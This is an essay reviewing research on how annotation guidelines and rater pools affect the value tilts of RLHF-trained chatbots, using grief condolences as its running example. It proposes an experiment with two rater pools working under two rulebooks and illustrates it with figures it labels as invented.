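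Even OpenAI's detailed instructions left some decisions to personal taste. For the final evaluations, labelers received definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with advice on how to trade them off. In borderline cases they had to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help with the task. Two labelers could follow this instruction and still choose different condolence messages. But the rule on truthfulness also warned against information of "questionable authenticity". A strict labeler might apply that to a reply promising that the dead person is in heaven, so instructions that don't mention religion could still favour the secular answer.

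OpenAI also changed the labelers' priorities during the project, from helpfulness when they produced the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Comparing labels from the same people under both sets of priorities would have measured the effect of the instructions directly. Ouyang and colleagues report no such comparison, but they call for research on how different instructions affect labels and models.

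Anthropic gave its raters much more freedom in the same year. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), American crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers from the chatbot and picked the more harmful of two. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them that "lying isn't helpful". It chose them for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement.

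On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent agreement among OpenAI's labelers. This difference doesn't establish that Anthropic's looser instructions reduced agreement, because the two companies compared different groups of raters and used different prompts and answers. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually poor.

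The largest reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. One explanation is that individual choices are very noisy, and the reward model averages out the noise, leaving preferences that the researchers shared. If so, some of the agreement arose without a detailed rulebook.

### How much room principles leave

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a set of principles settles which of two answers is better. They used 21 principles, including rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech, and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each principle favoured. They call the result consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, conflict if principles favour different answers, and indifference if none favours either. In cases of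 conflict or indifference, raters have what the paper calls discretion.

The researchers applied this test to two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human raters chose the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. The gap could reflect HH-RLHF's looser instructions, since PKU-SafeRLHF includes specific categories of harm, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

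Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters never saw the 21 principles, which Buyl and colleagues took from a later project. The consensus was also GPT-4o's reading of those principles, so some of the apparent arbitrariness is disagreement with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o itself acted as a rater, it departed from the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time.

When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF raters mostly favored the ones against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. They gave low priority to helpfulness, obedience and free speech, and no principle won every time. If a rulebook lists principles without ranking them, raters have to decide which matter more, and people in Ohio may decide differently from people in Uttar Pradesh. Buyl and colleagues did not compare groups of raters but hope that others will.

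For the question about grief, indifference may be the larger problem. If no principle concerns faith, devout and secular raters can both follow every principle and still choose opposite condolences. Adding principles may not solve this. Buyl and colleagues note that a longer list tends to reduce indifference but create more conflicts.

Training may also fail to pass raters' priorities on to the chatbot. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how much priority raters and models gave them, then counted how many pairs of principles two rankings put in opposite order. A reward model built on Llama-3 8B differed from the human raters of HH-RLHF on 14 per cent of pairs. The chatbot trained with such reward models differed on 71 per cent, about the same as the 69 per cent before training. For a Mistral chatbot, the figure rose from 39 to 44 per cent. A change in guidelines might therefore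 change the reward model but have little effect on the chatbot. However, these figures come from asking each chatbot which of two answers was better, and the answers it writes might show different priorities.

### Changing the rulebook and keeping the judge

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges which answer is less harmful by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Researchers can change the list while keeping the same model, which lets them study guidelines separately from raters.

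For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write a constitution. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, and left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each person had to cast at least 30 votes, or vote on every available statement, before adding one.

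The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed or rewrote duplicates, irrelevant statements and nonsense, 275 remained. The researchers had supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, but they doubt these had much effect on the outcome.

Huang and colleagues then used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of one group would agree with it by the same figure for the other group. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other supported a statement, it scored 0.72, just short of the cut-off of 0.723. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. Finally, they merged similar statements and turned them into instructions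 beginning "Choose the response that". (Sana and colleagues later used the resulting text to rank their panel models.)

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, though a statement needed support from at least 72 per cent of each group. The scoring would still not have protected the views of a religious minority whose members voted like everyone else on most statements, because they would not have formed a group of their own. The process also excluded any rule that seriously divided the two groups. If they had been divided over whether a chatbot should recommend prayer, the constitution would have included no rule about it.

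The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, training settings and random seed. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

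The model with the public constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a question can't be settled from the information given. The two models did equally well in general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On safety, human raters favoured one model about 53 per cent of the time, but it is unclear which one, because the paper calls the score "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table.

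The political comparison comes closest to testing value tilts. Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of American groups ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public constitution did not measurably change which groups the model resembled most. It lowered the model's resemblance to every group by two or three percentage points, probably because the model more often declined to give a political opinion.

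That fits a constitution that emphasises impartiality, but it doesn't show that guidelines can't change a political tilt. Judging by the comparison of the two texts, neither constitution included an instruction to become more conservative or more liberal. A constitution with such an instruction would be a positive control. Huang and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

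They also tried prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. These examples suggest that the rulebook affected when a model would commit to an answer, but they do not establish that either model followed particular principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that research on public constitutions had left that question open. It also cites research by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles made assistants fairly harmless, while specific principles gave finer control. To change advice about grief, a developer would probably need a rule about grief or religion.

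### Comparing a rulebook with people's own preferences

Another way to study a rulebook is to check whether people who have not seen it make the same choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) did this for the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the best answer was debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate answers by their own preference and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four to represent different realistic opinions, which gave participants a wider choice than four ordinary answers would have.

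GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If people already prefer what a rule requires, adding the rule won't make their choices much more alike. Guidelines on honesty may therefore have little effect on a rater swap, while guidelines on political speech could hide a disagreement. But an average of 80 per cent doesn't show how much people in different countries agreed with one another, and all the participants could read English. GPT-5 had also already been trained on human preference data, so some of its agreement with the participants may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

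OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of them. It did not report training one model on the old version and another on the new one, so the study measures how much the Model Spec differs from public opinion, but not how reducing that difference would affect a trained model.

### What the retraining studies told their raters

Shared guidelines are a more plausible explanation for some of the earlier results than for others.

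| Study | Instructions for judging | Evidence on differences between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Detailed instructions, screening and answers from researchers | Reward models predicted new labelers nearly as well as familiar ones |
| Ali and colleagues | A definition of each quality | Small gaps between groups' models |
| Goyal, Rosen and colleagues | One definition of toxicity and a test on examples | Models differed on individual comments |
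| Oh and colleagues, using PRISM | No guidelines on what makes a good answer | Each country's model tested only on its own country |
| Dey and colleagues, using Community Alignment | Follow your own preferences and ignore what others may value | Each country's model tested only on its own country |

Written rules are unlikely to explain whatever similarity exists among the country models trained on PRISM or Community Alignment. Limited candidate answers, prompts that rarely touched on values, and a shared base model are better explanations.

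Of these studies, InstructGPT is the one where the influence of guidelines is hardest to rule out, and the closest to commercial practice as Lambert describes it. The studies with the most diverse raters used the loosest instructions, while the study with the most detailed instructions used a small, screened team, so comparing them can't show how detailed instructions would affect diverse raters.

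### Two pools under two rulebooks

To separate the raters' influence from that of the guidelines, researchers could randomly split the Ohio and Uttar Pradesh pools in half. In each pool, one half would apply a detailed rulebook and the other would follow their own preferences. All four groups would judge the same varied answers, and the researchers would train a separate model on each group's choices.

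No rater should work under both conditions, because someone who has studied the rulebook may keep applying it. The researchers also should not select raters for their agreement with the research team, because that would remove some of the disagreement before the experiment began.

The table gives five possible results. The numbers are invented and show how often each model gives secular advice about grief.

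| Invented result | Ohio, own preference | Uttar Pradesh, own preference | Ohio, rulebook | Uttar Pradesh, rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rulebook hides a disagreement | 70% | 50% | 72% | 70% |
| The rulebook has no effect on a disagreement | 70% | 50% | 71% | 51% |
| The rulebook sets the tilt for both pools | 70% | 68% | 45% | 43% |
| The pools interpret the rulebook differently | 62% | 54% | 75% | 45% |
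| Neither the pool nor the rulebook matters | 70% | 68% | 71% | 69% |

When the rulebook hides a disagreement between the two pools, a gap of 20 points without it shrinks to 2 with it. Researchers who swapped raters only under the rulebook would have found almost no difference and might have wrongly concluded that the pools agreed. If the gap stays at 20 points, the rulebook probably doesn't address religious advice, or the raters ignore it.

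If the rulebook sets the tilt for both pools, their models move together by 25 points. That shift shows that training can change the tilt, which makes the small gap between the pools easier to trust. If neither the rulebook nor the choice of pool changes the tilt, the pools may agree, but the candidate answers, base model or training method may also be preventing a change. The researchers could add a rulebook that requires religious condolences as a positive control. If the models stay at about 70 per cent even then, the experiment cannot show whether the raters matter.

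Shared guidelines could also widen the gap between raters. Suppose the guidelines require raters to choose the most respectful reply. Raters in Ohio might think it respectful not to presume that a stranger is religious, while raters in Uttar Pradesh might think it disrespectful to ignore God after a death. Applying the same principle could then make the two groups disagree even if their personal preferences were fairly close.

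The rulebook's effect is the gap between the pools without it minus the gap with it, which in the first row is 20 − 2, or 18 points. This effect is harder to measure than either gap because it combines the random variation of four models. If retraining changes each model's score by a standard deviation of 3 points, a gap between two models has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, and the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 3 × √4, or 6 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 18 then runs from about 6 to 30. Training four models per group, each on a fresh random half of that group, would roughly halve the interval's width but would require 16 training runs.

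Researchers could save money by comparing the four groups' choices before training any models. If the raters' choices show no effect of the rulebook, the models' answers are unlikely to show one. Researchers should still report the choices alongside the final results, because a strongly optimised model gives much the same answers whether the majority of raters behind them is small or large. A rulebook might therefore change many people's choices without visibly changing the chatbot's answers.

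None of the studies described so far runs this experiment in full. Röttger and colleagues varied the guidelines within one pool of raters and trained no models. Ouyang and colleagues changed the labelers but kept the instructions, and Huang and colleagues changed the constitution but used a language model as the judge.

### Shared preferences and real-world rules

People often agree without shared guidelines. Participants in OpenAI's survey followed their own preferences and still mostly agreed with the Model Spec. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people in five countries chose the answers they liked, and the differences between countries were small. Annotation guidelines can't have produced that agreement. If raters in very different places keep making the same choices under loose instructions, the simplest explanation is that they want the same thing.

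This argument is strongest for qualities such as honesty and directness. It is weaker for religion or politics. OpenAI's participants disagreed with its rulebook more often about political content, and people who read English and take online surveys may be more like each other on these topics than their neighbours are. Raters without written rules may also guess what their employer wants, even when asked not to, as Community Alignment's raters were.

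A developer might also object that removing the guidelines makes the test unrealistic. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so the company uses rules of this kind to build its models. A developer who wants to know whether changing data vendors would change its chatbot should swap the raters under the guidelines it already uses. If the tilt stays the same, new raters alone won't remove it, even if they would have chosen differently without the rules.

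That answer holds only for the version of the guidelines the developer tested. OpenAI revises its Model Spec, and if it deletes a rule that had settled disagreements among raters, a value tilt that was the same whoever gave the feedback could start to depend on the raters.
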